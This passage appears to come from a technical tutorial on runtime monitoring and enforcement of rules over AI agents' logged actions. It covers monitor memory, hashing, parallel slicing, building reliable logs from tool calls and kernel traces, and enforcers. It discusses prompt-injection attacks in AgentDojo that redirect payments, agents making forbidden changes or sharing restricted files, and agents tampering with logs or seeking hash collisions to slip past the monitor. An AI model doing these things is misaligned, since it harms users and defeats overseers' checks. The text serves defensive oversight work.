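To check time limits, MarQ can treat the time-stamp as another value in the event, store it at creation, and compare it at deletion. For f2 the difference is 7 − 1 = 6, so MarQ reports the missed deadline at @7, as MonPoly does. But if the agent never deletes f3, its automaton receives no further event and cannot detect the missed deadline. A periodic clock event without a file name would solve this because it belongs to every slice, but the monitor would have to update every copy of the automaton at each clock event.

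### Choosing a method

The approval rule works with all three methods, and slicing is the easiest to implement. MonPoly fits the deadline and limit rules best because it supports time limits and counting. The descent rule is easier to write as a recursive definition in VeriMon or DejaVu than as an automaton for MarQ. One log can go to several monitors, so each rule can use a different method.

| | Finite tables (MonPoly, VeriMon) | BDDs (DejaVu) | Slicing (JavaMOP, MarQ) |
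|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | only where another part of the formula supplies the values | anywhere | anywhere in the property for one slice |
| Counting | built in, along with sums and averages | one more variable than the limit | easy for events about one object; across objects, MarQ needs free variables |
| Relations between objects | joins of tables; chains of any length in VeriMon | quantifiers and recursive rules, but the BDDs can become very large | a fixed number of objects per slice; MarQ can also follow chains |
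| Speed | slows down as tables and joins grow | high if the stored sets have a compact BDD | high with one parameter, but the number of copies can grow exponentially with more |
| Output | all violating values, with the time | the event at which the rule fails | the objects whose monitor copy found a violation; JavaMOP can also run the user's own code |

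## Keeping memory and running time under control as objects accumulate

With all three methods, the monitor has to store some information about past objects. On a long run, the amount often depends more on the rule's wording than on the tool.

### Why no data structure can avoid the growth

A monitor for the approval rule needs different memory contents for each possible set of approved files, as the count of automaton states showed. If there are S possible sets, the monitor needs at least log₂ S bits of memory, because m bits can take only 2^m different values.

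S depends on how the files are named. If the system numbers a million files from 1 to 1,000,000, one bit per file is enough, which comes to 125,000 bytes. If a name can be any string of 64 bytes, a set of a million names takes at least 61.7 million bytes. Writing the names out in full takes 64 million bytes, so even perfect compression saves less than 4%.

This argument holds for any data structure, including tables, BDDs and monitor copies. Basin and colleagues also conclude in their retrospective that, in the worst case, a monitor for `once p(x)` needs memory proportional to the size of the trace so far.

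Propositional formulas can need much less memory than first-order ones. The formula `once approve_all` needs one bit however long the run lasts, and `once[0,5] approve_all` needs only the time of the latest approval. Formulas with deadlines can need more, because a thousand requests in one second can leave a thousand verdicts open. When two open verdicts are bound to be the same, a monitor called Aerial reports this and keeps only one of them, so its memory grows only with the logarithm of the number of events per time unit. Another monitor, Hydra, reads the log at several positions at once and rereads events instead of storing them. Both monitors are limited to propositional formulas, so they cannot track individual objects.

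### All objects, live objects or recent objects

Suppose an agent creates a million files a day at a steady pace, each with a new 64-byte name, and 200 files are live at any moment. Someone approves each file once, and a timestamp takes 8 bytes.

| The monitor keeps | Formula | Rows after a day | Storage after a day | Storage after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every file ever approved | once approve(o) | 1,000,000 | 64 MB | 23 GB |
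| live files | live(o) | 200 | 13 kB | 13 kB |
| files approved in the last hour | once[0,3600] approve(o) | 41,667 | 3 MB | 3 MB |

These figures include only names and time-stamps. Pointers and temporary copies may multiply them several times.

The approval rule is in the first row and the limit rule is in the second. The deadline rule belongs with the third row because the monitor needs only the creations and deletions from the last few time units to check it.

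The descent rule is more expensive than any of these because the relation desc(x, y) never loses a pair. If the agent starts a million processes a day and each has ten ancestors, the table gains ten million pairs, or 1.3 GB. But a process that has ended can neither act nor start others, so the monitor can drop its row as a descendant:

desc(x, y) := spawn(x, y)
or ((previous desc(x, y)) and not end(y))
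or exists z: ((previous desc(x, z)) and spawn(z, y)).

With 200 live processes, 2,000 pairs remain. Ancestors that have ended stay in the table while they have live descendants, because someone may still revoke them. This version requires that the system never reuse process identifiers.

Temporary tables can be much larger than the stored ones. For the limit rule with three variables, the monitor keeps only the 200 live files between events, but the 8 million combinations of those files take up 1.5 GB if a table-based monitor writes them all out.

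### Rewriting a rule to store less

The approval rule takes less memory to monitor if each approval covers only one deletion, as in the version that lets DejaVu reuse numbers. The monitor then keeps only approved files that the agent has not deleted yet. If people approve only live files, it stores at most 200 rows. Every violation of the old rule also violates the new one, but the new rule may raise more alarms. If the log records attempted deletions and the first attempt fails, the second counts as unapproved.

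A time limit also makes the rule stricter:

delete(o) → once[0,3600] approve(o).

A file that someone approves in the morning now needs a second approval in the afternoon.

The same change weakens a rule about revoked keys. The original, use(k) → not once revoke(k), makes the monitor keep every revoked key forever. Suppose the author replaces it with

use(k) → not once[0,30d] revoke(k),

where 30d stands for 30 days. An agent that holds on to a revoked key for 31 days can then use it without an alarm.

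A monitor that discards old permissions raises unnecessary alarms, while one that discards old prohibitions misses violations. The 30-day limit is safe only if something else makes old keys harmless, such as the system refusing every key more than 30 days old. The monitor can then discard revocations more than 30 days old, because the revoked keys are at least as old and the system will refuse them.

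### Replacing long names with short codes

HashMon extends MonPoly by hashing long values, which saves memory without changing the rule but can introduce errors. *Randomized First-Order Monitoring with Hashing* (2022) describes the method and shows how to compute an upper bound on the probability of an error.

At the start of a run, HashMon randomly chooses a hash function that turns any value into a 63-bit code. It then stores and compares these codes instead of the values themselves. A million approved files take 8 MB instead of 64 MB, although the table still gains a row with each approval. The lower bound above does not rule out this saving, because it applies only to monitors that never make mistakes.

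HashMon leaves values unhashed if it has to print them. To benefit from hashing, the author of the approval rule can remove the file name from the output:

exists o: (delete(o) and not once approve(o)).

The monitor then reports only the time-point, and the operator looks up the name in the log.

An error occurs when two names have the same code, which has a probability of at most about 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ for any two names. With a million approved files, the probability of missing an unapproved deletion is at most 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, or about one in three trillion. For the rule about revoked keys, a collision would cause a false alarm instead.

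These probabilities hold when the events do not depend on the choice of hash function. An agent that can see which of its actions raise alarms could in principle search for a name with the same hash code as an approved one, though with 63-bit codes it would need an enormous number of attempts.

Hashing does not help with short names and does not work for values that the formula adds up or compares by size. On one test formula, it increased memory use because MonPoly could no longer share parts of its tables.

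In tests by HashMon's developers, HashMon needed 26 and 12 MiB of memory on two rules, while DejaVu needed 984 and 972 MiB. This advantage came from MonPoly's tables, since hashing made almost no difference on these logs. MonPoly was more than six times faster than DejaVu on the first rule but 81 times slower on the second.

### Dividing the events among several monitors

If one monitor is too slow or runs out of memory, several can share the work. In *Scalable Online First-Order Monitoring*, Schneider, Basin and colleagues divide the events among parallel copies of an ordinary monitor such as MonPoly or DejaVu. This method is called data slicing. Unlike in trace slicing, each copy checks the full first-order formula for many objects.

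For the approval rule, a hash function assigns each file name to a machine. The events approve(f1) and delete(f1) contain the same name, so they go to the same machine. With four machines, each stores about a quarter of the approved files. An event without a file name, such as approve_all, has to go to all four.

This method does not help with the limit rule, because the monitor must count every creation and deletion in one place. It would help with a separate limit for each user, because each machine could count its own users' files.

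Rules with several variables require some duplication. Suppose a blocked user must not read a sealed file. The violations are

read(u, o) and once block(u) and once seal(o).

Sixteen machines can form a 4 × 4 grid in which the user determines the row and the file determines the column. A read event contains both values and goes to one machine. A block event contains only the user, so it goes to all four machines in that user's row. A seal event contains only the file, so it goes to all four machines in that file's column. For any user and file, one machine therefore receives all three events.

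The best grid depends on how often each event occurs. In the table, 80% of the events are reads, and the load is the share of all events that each machine receives. Without duplication, the load would be 6.25%.

| Grid | Copies of each block event | Copies of each seal event | Load with 10% blocks and 10% seals | Load with 19% blocks and 1% seals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 4 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
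| 16 × 1 | 1 | 16 | 15.6% | 7.2% |

Schneider and colleagues' program tries all possible grids and chooses the one with the lowest estimated load. The estimate needs event frequencies, which an organisation can take from earlier logs. If the frequencies change during a run, the monitors can switch to another grid, but they must then exchange parts of their stored tables. Schneider, Basin and colleagues developed a method for this in *Adaptive Online First-Order Monitoring*.

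An older slicing method divided the events by one variable at a time. This works badly when the same kind of event appears twice in a formula, as in a rule against two people opening a vault within a minute:

open(x) and once[0,60] open(y) and x ≠ y.

Each event gives a value to only one of the two variables at a time, so the older method sends it to every machine. Joint slicing considers both variables together. On a 2 × 2 grid, it sends an event to one row as a value of x and to one column as a value of y, which together contain three of the four machines. On a 10 × 10 grid, it sends the event to 19 of the 100 machines.

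A very active user can overload one row of the grid, so the program can treat frequent values separately and divide their events by the other variables. In the tests, this made the load nearly even again.

A machine that lacks some events may also report violations that did not occur, so the program discards any report about values that belong to another machine. Basin (2014) states the general requirement that, when a log is divided, the combined output must contain every actual violation and nothing else.

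A finished log can also be cut by time. Consecutive pieces have to overlap by as much time as the formula reaches into the past or future. An overlap of one hour is enough if approvals expire after an hour, but if they never expire, each piece would have to include the entire log before it, which makes cutting by time useless.

### Throughput

According to Schneider and colleagues, a single first-order monitor can process a few thousand events per second. They tested data slicing with artificial logs on a 24-core server. One rule combined three kinds of events that all share a value, which is the easiest case to divide. With one copy of MonPoly, the delay reached 27 seconds at 15,000 events per second. With 16 copies, it stayed below one second even at 75,000.

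TimelyMon divides the work inside the monitor instead of running several complete monitors. Reese, Castro G. Silva and Traytel (*TimelyMon*, 2024) tested it on logs of up to 500,000 events. With one worker process, it was slower than MonPoly but faster than VeriMon. Adding a second worker reduced its running time by almost 40% in one test where some events arrived late. It was slowest when all events arrived in random order.

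### Nokia, Google and the Internet Computer

In a data collection campaign by Nokia, the phones of 180 participants uploaded data such as locations and calls to a database. A script copied the data to a second database, which anonymised it and passed it to a third. Participants could delete their data from the first database, and the deletion had to reach the others. Two of the rules allowed 30 hours for changes to reach the second database. A monitor must therefore keep many events from the last 30 hours, and Schneider and colleagues report that a single copy of MonPoly needed a lot of memory for these rules.

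They replayed one busy day of this log, with 9.5 million events, at up to 5,000 times its original speed. With four copies of MonPoly, their system could process more than 500,000 events per second. Further copies brought little improvement, because a single process had to read and distribute all the events. Basin, Gras and colleagues therefore argue in *Scalable Online Monitoring of Distributed Systems* that such monitors should read from several sources in parallel.

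According to Basin and colleagues, the logs in the Google study contained 100 times as many events as Nokia's. They covered about 35,000 computers over two years and contained 26 billion events, which took up 0.4 TB when compressed. The rules concerned the configuration of computers that accessed sensitive resources, time limits on authentication tokens, and the software in use during access.

For each rule, Basin and colleagues divided the log into 10,000 slices and used 1,000 computers, each processing about ten slices. Checking one rule took between 2 and 12 hours. The original events had arrived at an average of about 400 per second, so they needed the computers mainly to work through two years of logs in a few hours.

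In *Monitoring the Internet Computer*, Basin, Dietiker and colleagues wrote eight rules for this network, whose machines produce about 1,500 log entries per second, or more than 400 GB a day. Live monitoring was the harder test in their study. Four of the rules needed detailed log entries that the live system does not record, so the researchers tested the other four on three hours of live logs. Preprocessing reduced 16.9 million entries to 1.55 million events, an average of 144 per second, so MonPoly had to process each event in about 7 milliseconds on average to keep up.

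| What counts as a violation | Time per event | Memory | Live monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine logs an error or a critical problem | 3.9 ms | 11 MiB | kept up |
| A data centre has more than two unplanned reboots in 30 minutes | 3.5 ms | 11 MiB | kept up |
| A machine logs much more or less than others in its group | unfinished after 4 hours | not reported | fell behind after about 13 minutes |
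| A machine tries to connect to one that was not in its group during the last 15 minutes | unfinished after 4 hours | not reported | fell behind immediately |

Basin and colleagues found that the last two rules make MonPoly store many snapshots of the table of group members, in proportion to the number of time-points per second. These rules also require a lot of computation for every event and machine. Data slicing helped but did not make them fast enough. The researchers suspect that this is because slicing divides the events but not the time-points, so every copy of the monitor still has to perform an update for each time-point.

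The author of a rule can avoid some snapshots by storing changes instead. Suppose a rule concerns files that were live at some time in the last 15 minutes. With 200 live files and 100 time-points per second, a monitor that stores a snapshot for each time-point needs 18 million rows for once[0,900] live(o). The alternative

live(o) or once[0,900] delete(o)

needs only the 200 live files and the latest deletions, about 10,400 at a million files a day. The two versions differ slightly, because the second counts the 15 minutes from the deletion and the first from the last time-point at which the file was live.

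### When the monitor falls behind

A monitor keeps up only if it can process events at least as fast as they arrive on average. If 200 events arrive per second and the monitor can process 150, then 180,000 events are waiting after an hour. A new event then waits 20 minutes to be processed, and an agent can do a lot of damage in that time.

Short delays after a burst of events are normal, but a steadily rising delay is a sign of overload. On the Internet Computer, the two rules that the monitor kept up with had regular short delays, but the longest delay did not grow over time. To measure the delay, Schneider and colleagues added a timestamped marker to the events every second and recorded when it came out of the monitor. An operator can do the same on a live system.

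Tracking memory use can reveal problems earlier. If memory use keeps growing while the number of live objects stays the same, the rule probably stores every object ever seen, or the log is missing deletions. An agent can also increase memory use by creating huge numbers of files, whether or not it intends to disrupt the monitor.

Events waiting to be processed also take up space. When that space runs out, the logging system must either make the agent wait or drop events. A lost approval leads to a false alarm, but a lost revocation can hide a violation, so once events are missing, the absence of alarms is weak evidence that no violation occurred.

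A cautious operator sets limits on the monitor's delay and memory use before the run, and slows or pauses the agent when the monitor exceeds them. The operator should also save the full log to disk so that a monitor can check it again later. Rules that need a lot of time or memory to check can run in a separate process or on the finished log, so that they don't delay the others.

If the monitor crashes, it should restart with its earlier tables, because with empty ones it would miss every use of a previously revoked key. Schneider and colleagues' system saves MonPoly's tables every ten seconds, which causes a brief delay each time. After a crash, the monitor can load the latest copy and process the events since that save.

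## Obtaining a log of an AI agent's actions that the monitor can rely on

A monitor can only check the events in its log. An AI agent exchanges messages with a user and calls tools. The harness, the program that runs the model and carries out its tool calls, records both. Someone has to translate this record into events such as delete(f1) before a monitor can read it. A mistake in the translation can lead to a wrong verdict even if the formula is correct.

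### From tool calls to events

Suppose an agent manages documents in an online office. Part of its record might look like this:

| Entry in the record | Event | What the translation depends on |
|---|---|---|
| call create_document("Budget"), result: number 4817 | create(4817) | the result, because the call contains only a title |
| the agent asks whether to delete "Budget", and the user answers "yes" | approve(4817) | the agent's question, because the answer names no document |
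| call delete_document(4817), result: success | delete(4817) | the result, because a failed call deletes nothing |
| call run_command("python tidy.py"), result: success | unknown | some other record of what the script did |

If the log contained delete(4817) for a failed call, live(4817) would become false while the document still existed, and the limit rule would count one document too few. Catching failed attempts as well requires two event names. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) distinguishes proposed calls from executed ones. The approval rule can then apply to proposed deletions, while the limit rule counts only executed ones.

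A record of executed changes can reveal violations that are easy to miss in a conversation transcript. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) recorded every database change in 2,160 simulated customer-service episodes. Human reviewers confirmed 11 episodes in which the agent made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a booking against company policy. A language model that judged the transcripts passed at least 10 of the 11. A simple program caught all 11 by checking for changes in tasks that required none. The program identified those tasks from the benchmark's answer key, which a deployed system would not have.

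Each tool also needs an event name. A developer can assign names by hand if there are only a few dozen tools. Kekatos and colleagues used keywords in the tools' names instead, and their first list of approval keywords included "ack", for "acknowledge". Those letters also occur in "slack", so 595 calls to tools such as invite_user_to_slack counted as approvals and suppressed every later alarm in the same run. Because of another keyword, "transaction", reading a list of past payments counted as making a payment. After they corrected these errors, the keywords classified 47 of 54 hand-labelled tools correctly.

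Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting tools to models, also lets developers label a tool as one that only reads data or one that may destroy data. By default, an unlabeled tool counts as one that may do damage. The labels are only hints, and developers can get them wrong.

The log should also give each object a single identifier that no other object shares. The paths report.txt and ./report.txt can refer to the same file, so the translation should convert both to one form. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) presents a benchmark for office assistants that includes three contacts called John Chen: two outside lawyers, one of them no longer active, and an internal manager. An event approve(John Chen) could refer to any of the three, so the log should use the contact's ID number instead.

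The log must record the creation of an agent as an event, as it does for any other object. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of a widely used standard for recording what software does, has a separate type of entry for creating an agent. If the entry also identifies the agent that requested the new one, the translation can produce the event spawn(x, y), which the descent rule uses.

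Objects that already exist when the log begins need an event as well. Recording them as create(o) would give them false creation times and could trigger the deadline rule. The harness can write found(o) for each of them instead, and the author can extend the definition to

live(o) = (not delete(o)) since (create(o) or found(o)).

### Objects that no tool call names

The command "python tidy.py" may create thousands of files whose names don't appear in the command. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces one harness's description of its command-line tool, which warns the model that the harness does not track which files a command touches. If the log contained only such tool calls, the monitor would never count these files when checking the limit rule.

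A simple remedy is to compare the working folder before and after each command. Every new file becomes a create event and every missing file a delete event. *EPISTEME* (2026), a prototype for coding agents, does this by hashing every file. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), a research assistant, makes a similar comparison and does not assume that a file is unchanged just because its size and modification time are the same.

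The comparison has several gaps:

- It misses files that a command creates and deletes before it finishes, so the agent could exceed the limit on live files for a few seconds without an alarm.
- It does not give the order of the changes.
- If two agents work in the same folder at once, it cannot tell which of them made a change.
- It covers only one folder. *EPISTEME* therefore runs commands in a sandbox that confines them to this folder and cuts off network access.

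Observed changes also help check names and declarations. *SABER* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, records tool calls and shell commands in one stream together with the changes they cause. In one of its examples, the agent can choose between two plausible tools for freeing space, one that moves some files and one that deletes a cache shared by several users.

Recording events in the kernel, the core of the operating system, closes some of these gaps, because programs need the kernel to start processes and open files. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, mark an agent's process and pass the mark on in four cases:

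1. A marked process starts another process.
2. A marked process writes to a file.
3. Any process reads a marked file.
4. A marked process ends, in which case its parent receives the mark.

In a test of Agent-Warden, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an unrelated program on the same computer later read it. Langfuse, a tool that records what an agent's own software reports, did not show the connection. Each of Agent-Warden's two versions recovered the full chain in all 30 of its runs on each of two computers. Agent-Warden slowed a demanding test program by 0.2% to 3.5%.

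The mark belongs to the file itself rather than its name, so it survives renaming. An identifier attached to the file in the same way would prevent the false alarm about f9 and the hidden violation involving f2 and f8. But the marks disappear when the computer restarts, and Agent-Warden doesn't detect every way of accessing a file. The marks are also too broad for the descent rule, because a program receives one just by reading an agent's file. For that rule, the log should use only the events in which one process starts another.

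*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses labels that also identify the exchange with the model that led to an action. With these labels, it can trace effects back to that exchange even when they occur much later or in a separate process. The average overhead is below 8%.

Raw system records contain far more detail than most rules need. According to *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a typical agent action produces tens of kilobytes of trace, mostly from loading programs and routine checks. The paper's filter keeps lasting file changes, attempts to use the network, and output that the user sees. That is enough for many approval decisions, but a monitor that enforces a strict limit on live files also needs records of temporary files.

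The kernel tracks processes but not sub-agents, and a sub-agent may share a process with its parent. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) therefore keeps the agent's reports separate from the events observed on the machine. Its program links a tool call to a process only if exactly one observed process matches the command within a short time. If several match, it makes no link, because attributing an action to the wrong agent can be worse than leaving it unattributed.

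Even a single match can be wrong if the program missed the true process. The program's portable version takes snapshots at intervals, so it can miss a process that starts and ends between two of them. This version also added between 62% and 409% to the median running time in three tests.

For sub-agents, the harness is the better source, because it can identify which agent requested each one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the task of keeping records coherent across several agents to the operator of the layer that coordinates them.

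### Five general rules on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested how well general rules work on logs that researchers already have. They translated recorded runs from three benchmarks into events and replayed them through MonPoly. AgentDojo contains tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work, with and without hidden instructions from an attacker. STAC contains the 483 chains of individually harmless tool calls, and R-Judge contains agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

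Each of the five rules requires an earlier approval for one class of action: destroying something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or operating and configuring a device. The violations of the rule about money, for example, are

financial(a) and not once approve(a).

The table shows how often at least one rule raised an alarm. The AgentDojo figures are for GPT-4o, and the brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

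| Benchmark | Harmful runs | With an alarm | Harmless runs | With an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 483 | 71.8% [67.7, 75.7] | none | – |
| AgentDojo | 1,931 successful attacks | 70.1% | 123 | 29.3% [22.0, 37.8] |
| R-Judge | 301 | 23.6% | 270 | 16.3% |

Most of these alarms did not depend on temporal logic. The AgentDojo runs contain no approvals, so "not once approve(a)" is always true and the formula reduces to financial(a). Explicit approvals occur in only 6 of the 483 STAC chains and 2 of the 571 R-Judge records. None of the benchmarks has time-stamps, so no rule could use a deadline. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of forbidden keywords would have given the same verdicts.

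A rule that raises an alarm on every payment can't separate theft from ordinary business. On the banking tasks, the five rules together raised an alarm in 97.4% of successful attacks but also in 79.2% of harmless runs. On the travel tasks, which involve few payments or messages, the figures were 16.5% and 11.1%. The rate on R-Judge is low because many of its unsafe records contain bad advice or private information in free text, and these rules don't check the meaning of text.

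The alarms often came early enough to be useful. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule raised an alarm before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. In another 17.7%, the alarm came at that call.

The results also depend on how the translation classifies tools. Across four classifications, detection on AgentDojo ranged from 69.0% to 79.9% and alarms on harmless runs from 26.0% to 43.9%. Detection on STAC ranged from 61.7% to 73.1%.

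On STAC, a program that Kekatos and colleagues wrote gave the same results as MonPoly, VeriMon and DejaVu. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, MonPoly and a purpose-built monitor reported the same six violations among 32 time-points from 18 simulated missions. Such agreement makes an error in one monitor's algorithm unlikely, but it can't reveal an error in the translation, because all the monitors read the same translated events.

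### Binding a rule to the payee

The general rule about money ignores who receives it. Consider two banking runs in which the agent reads its inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In one, the money goes to a supplier who appears in the past transactions. In the other, it goes to an account that appears only in an email from an attacker. The sequence of tools is the same, but a rule with a variable for the payee can distinguish the runs:

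transfer(p) and not once known_payee(p).

On GPT-4o's banking runs, this rule raised far fewer false alarms than the general one and missed only a few more attacks.

| Rule | Successful attacks with an alarm | Harmless runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any transfer without approval | 79.2% [75.7, 82.3] | 44.0% [26.7, 62.9] |
| Transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% [66.1, 73.6] | 24.0% [11.5, 43.4] |

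If 10 of 1,000 runs were attacks, the general rule would catch about 8 of them and raise 436 false alarms, while the rule with a payee would catch 7 and raise 238. That is still too many false alarms for a system that stops the agent at each one. A similar rule for emails to unknown recipients reduced the false-alarm rate from 15.2% to 10.9% and the detection rate from 42.5% to 39.2%.

The intervals for harmless runs are wide and overlap because there were only 25 such banking runs, so the 20-point drop corresponds to five runs. Kekatos and colleagues therefore pooled harmless runs from all the model configurations in AgentDojo. The payee rule removed the alarm in 75 of 700 banking runs and added none, and the email rule removed it in 37 of 1,376 office runs and added none. McNemar's test, which compares the number of changes in each direction, gave p-values of 5.3 × 10⁻²³ for the payee rule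 and 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ for the email rule.

These p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. The new rules only add a condition to the old ones, so they could not have added any alarms. The pooled runs also repeat the same small set of tasks with different models, so they are not independent. The size of the drop, about 11 percentage points for banking and 3 for office work, is more informative. The payee rule reduced false alarms for 20 of 22 models and left them unchanged for the other two.

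The payee rule is only as reliable as the events behind known_payee(p). Text that an attacker plants in the agent's inputs can mislead a rule that trusts whatever the log contains. The log therefore has to record provenance, meaning where each value came from, and the rule should accept a payee only if the name came back in answer to a lookup that the agent actually made. With t for the number of a tool call, the definition becomes

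known_payee(p) := exists t: (result(t, p) and once lookup(t)).

The necessary identifier is often already available. In OpenTelemetry's format, for example, a tool call and its response share one. Kekatos and colleagues found that tying provenance to a lookup stopped the manipulation they tested without changing detection or false alarms on the original runs. This does not help if an attacker controls the tool that answers the lookup.

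The study replayed finished runs, so it shows when a rule would have raised an alarm, but not what the agent would have done if something had stopped it. The detailed results come from a version of GPT-4o released in May 2024, and current agents carry out much longer tasks.

The study also didn't test an agent that creates huge numbers of objects. In the speed tests, MonPoly needed only 8 to 14 MB of memory, even for 50 copies of the STAC log. But that log has only a few hundred time-points and almost no approvals, so the monitor had very little to store. The tests therefore don't show how MonPoly would perform with an agent that creates a million files, each with its own approval.

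### Approvals and the twelve proposed fields

Each AgentDojo run has exactly one user message, which sets the task, so even better software for reading the runs would find no approvals. STAC chains average 2.61 user messages, but only 3 of the 483 contain an approval before the harmful step.

τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, is different because its policy requires the agent to ask before it changes anything. Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 of its recorded runs, which have 7.08 user messages on average. In 1,039 of them, or 52.5%, the user gave explicit permission before a change, always in reply to a message from the agent. Approvals are thus common in agent records when the user has a chance to give them. τ-bench contains no attacks, however, so it can't show how many attacks the approval rules would detect.

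A user's free-text "yes" must be translated into an event that identifies the object it applies to. If the agent asks about two bookings in one message, the translation must specify which of them the answer covers. It is safer for the harness to show the user a specific action, ask for confirmation, and record the answer with that action's number.

To make such rules testable, Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every event. A monitor could use them as follows:

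| Field | Possible use in a rule |
|---|---|
| timestamp | deadlines and expiry of approvals |
| actor | which agent or person acted |
| tool, action | the name of the event |
| object, recipient | the values of the variables |
| source | where a value came from |
| approval_id | which approval covers the action |
| session_id | whether something happened in this run or an earlier one |
| state_before, state_after | what the action changed |
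| trust_domain | whether information came from a trusted system |

The benchmarks provide the tool and the action, and often the object or recipient, but no timestamps, approval numbers, session numbers, states or trust domains.

These fields are enough for the approval and deadline rules. For the limit rule, the two state fields can reveal files that a script created. The descent rule needs both a parent and a child, which a spawn event can store as actor and object. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) instead uses a separate delegation field containing the requesting agent and a link to its request. It also separates the proposed action, the approval, the executed command and its effects.

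Kekatos and colleagues think recording the fields adds little overhead because the harness has all the information when it makes a call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), by contrast, says links between events take more resources to record and search at scale than any other part of a log. Storing the source of one value is easy, but it may be hard to trace the value back through thousands of calls. There is also no common format yet, which the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists as an open problem.

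### Facts that never reach the log

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if every relevant entry in a log lacks a field that a rule needs, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent obeyed the rule. Logging more events of the same kind doesn't help. Huang argues more generally that if two runs produce the same log and only one of them breaks a rule, no checker that reads only the log can be right about both. For example, the log may be the same whether a manager approved a deletion by telephone or never approved it.

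Nian and colleagues allow the verdict "undecidable" for such cases, but MonPoly lacks this verdict and treats a missing event as one that never happened. Before relying on a monitor, its operator should therefore list the event names in each formula and confirm with a trial run that the harness produces all of them.

Some of the missing facts are in other systems. In one of Wu and Gong's cases, a well-meaning user asks an assistant to share a folder with a new engineer, and the assistant does so. Only managers and the personnel department are allowed to see one file in the folder, the "Team Reference Sheet", but neither the file's name nor the tool's response shows this restriction.

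Wu and Gong tested five models on 60 cases with hidden facts of this kind, and each model broke the policy in 54 to 59 of them. Adding the general policy to the instructions reduced the overall violation rate from 95.3% to 40.7%, but the models still had no information about which files and people the policy applied to. Wu and Gong also compared two automatic checkers on these runs and an equal number of runs from harmless cases. A checker that saw only the visible content classified 68.8% of the runs correctly, and one that also had the organisation's data classified 93.0% correctly. The 93.0% figure is probably optimistic, because Wu and Gong built the cases themselves and supplied complete data for them.

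A first-order monitor can use such facts if other systems write them to the log as events. Let restrict(d) and release(d) mark when a document becomes restricted and when it becomes open again, and let join(p) and leave(p) mark when a person joins or leaves the personnel department. For a document reserved for that department, the violations are

share(d, p) and ((not release(d)) since restrict(d)) and not ((not leave(p)) since join(p)).

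Every document that is already restricted and every current member of the department also needs an event at the start of the log.

Facts in the log can also fail to reach the checker. Im tested checks that could reject an agent's database changes and found that they did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. In the episodes he traced, the checks rejected valid requests because they worked from a summary that left out the order's status and the customer's proof of identity.

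A full log can contain passwords and private messages. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends showing each reader only the parts they need and giving each action the same identifier in every reader's version. It also notes that a record may show that the agent sent a message but not which request authorised the recipient.

The log also has to be protected from the agent, which might change or delete a log file on the same computer if it has access to the command line. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, each entry contains a hash of the one before it, so a changed entry no longer matches the hash in the next one. In their tests, the full system detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry, and added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Sending each event to a separate computer immediately makes it harder for the agent to tamper with the only copy.

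A regular inventory of files can reveal a file whose creation was never recorded, which a hash chain can't do because it protects only events that reach the recorder. If live(o) holds for 200 files and the inventory lists 230, at least 30 files are missing from the monitor's count, and its verdicts on the limit rule are unreliable until someone finds out why.

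## Blocking an action that would violate a rule

When a monitor reports the unapproved deletion of f2 at @7, the file is already gone. An enforcer checks the action before it happens and can stop it. For an AI agent, the harness sends each proposed tool call to the enforcer and waits for the answer before running it.

### Refusing an action and causing one

An enforcer has only limited control over a system. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) therefore assigns capabilities to each kind of event. The enforcer can suppress an event if it can stop the action, and cause an event if it can make the system carry out the action. It can only observe the rest. For the running rules, the capabilities could be as follows:

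| Event | The enforcer can | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| create(o), delete(o), act(y) | suppress it | the agent needs the harness to carry it out |
| approve(o), revoke(x) | only observe it | a person decides |
| purge(o) | cause it | the harness deletes the file without a request from the agent |

The enforcer only needs to refuse violating actions to enforce the approval and limit rules, as in the tool layer for two files. It can enforce the descent rule the same way, by refusing act(p4).

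For the deadline rule, the enforcer has to delete overdue files itself, which would break the approval rule in the case of f2. The separate event purge(o) resolves this conflict. The approval rule still covers only delete(o), and the deadline rule becomes

always for every o: create(o) → eventually[0,5] (delete(o) or purge(o)).

The definition of live(o) must also treat a purge as a deletion. The rule's author has now given the deadline priority over approval. If a purge also needed approval, no enforcer could guarantee both rules, because the person might never answer. If losing a file would be worse than keeping it too long, the purge can move it to an archive that the agent cannot reach.

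With these rules, enforcement changes the running log:

| Time | Event or request | Enforcer's response | Live files afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | create(f1) | allows it | f1 |
| 1 | create(f2) | allows it | f1, f2 |
| 2 | approve(f1) | observes it | f1, f2 |
| 3 | delete(f1) | allows it | f2 |
| 4 | create(f3) | allows it | f2, f3 |
| 6 | create(f4) | refuses it, because it would be the third live file | f2, f3 |
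| end of 6 | none | causes purge(f2) | f3 |
| 7 | delete(f2) | refuses it, because nobody approved it | f3 |
| end of 9 | none | causes purge(f3), if the agent has not deleted it | none |

The enforcer waits until the last moment to purge f2, in case the agent deletes it with approval first. Because of this delay, the enforcer blocks f4 in this run, though it would have allowed f4 just after the purge.

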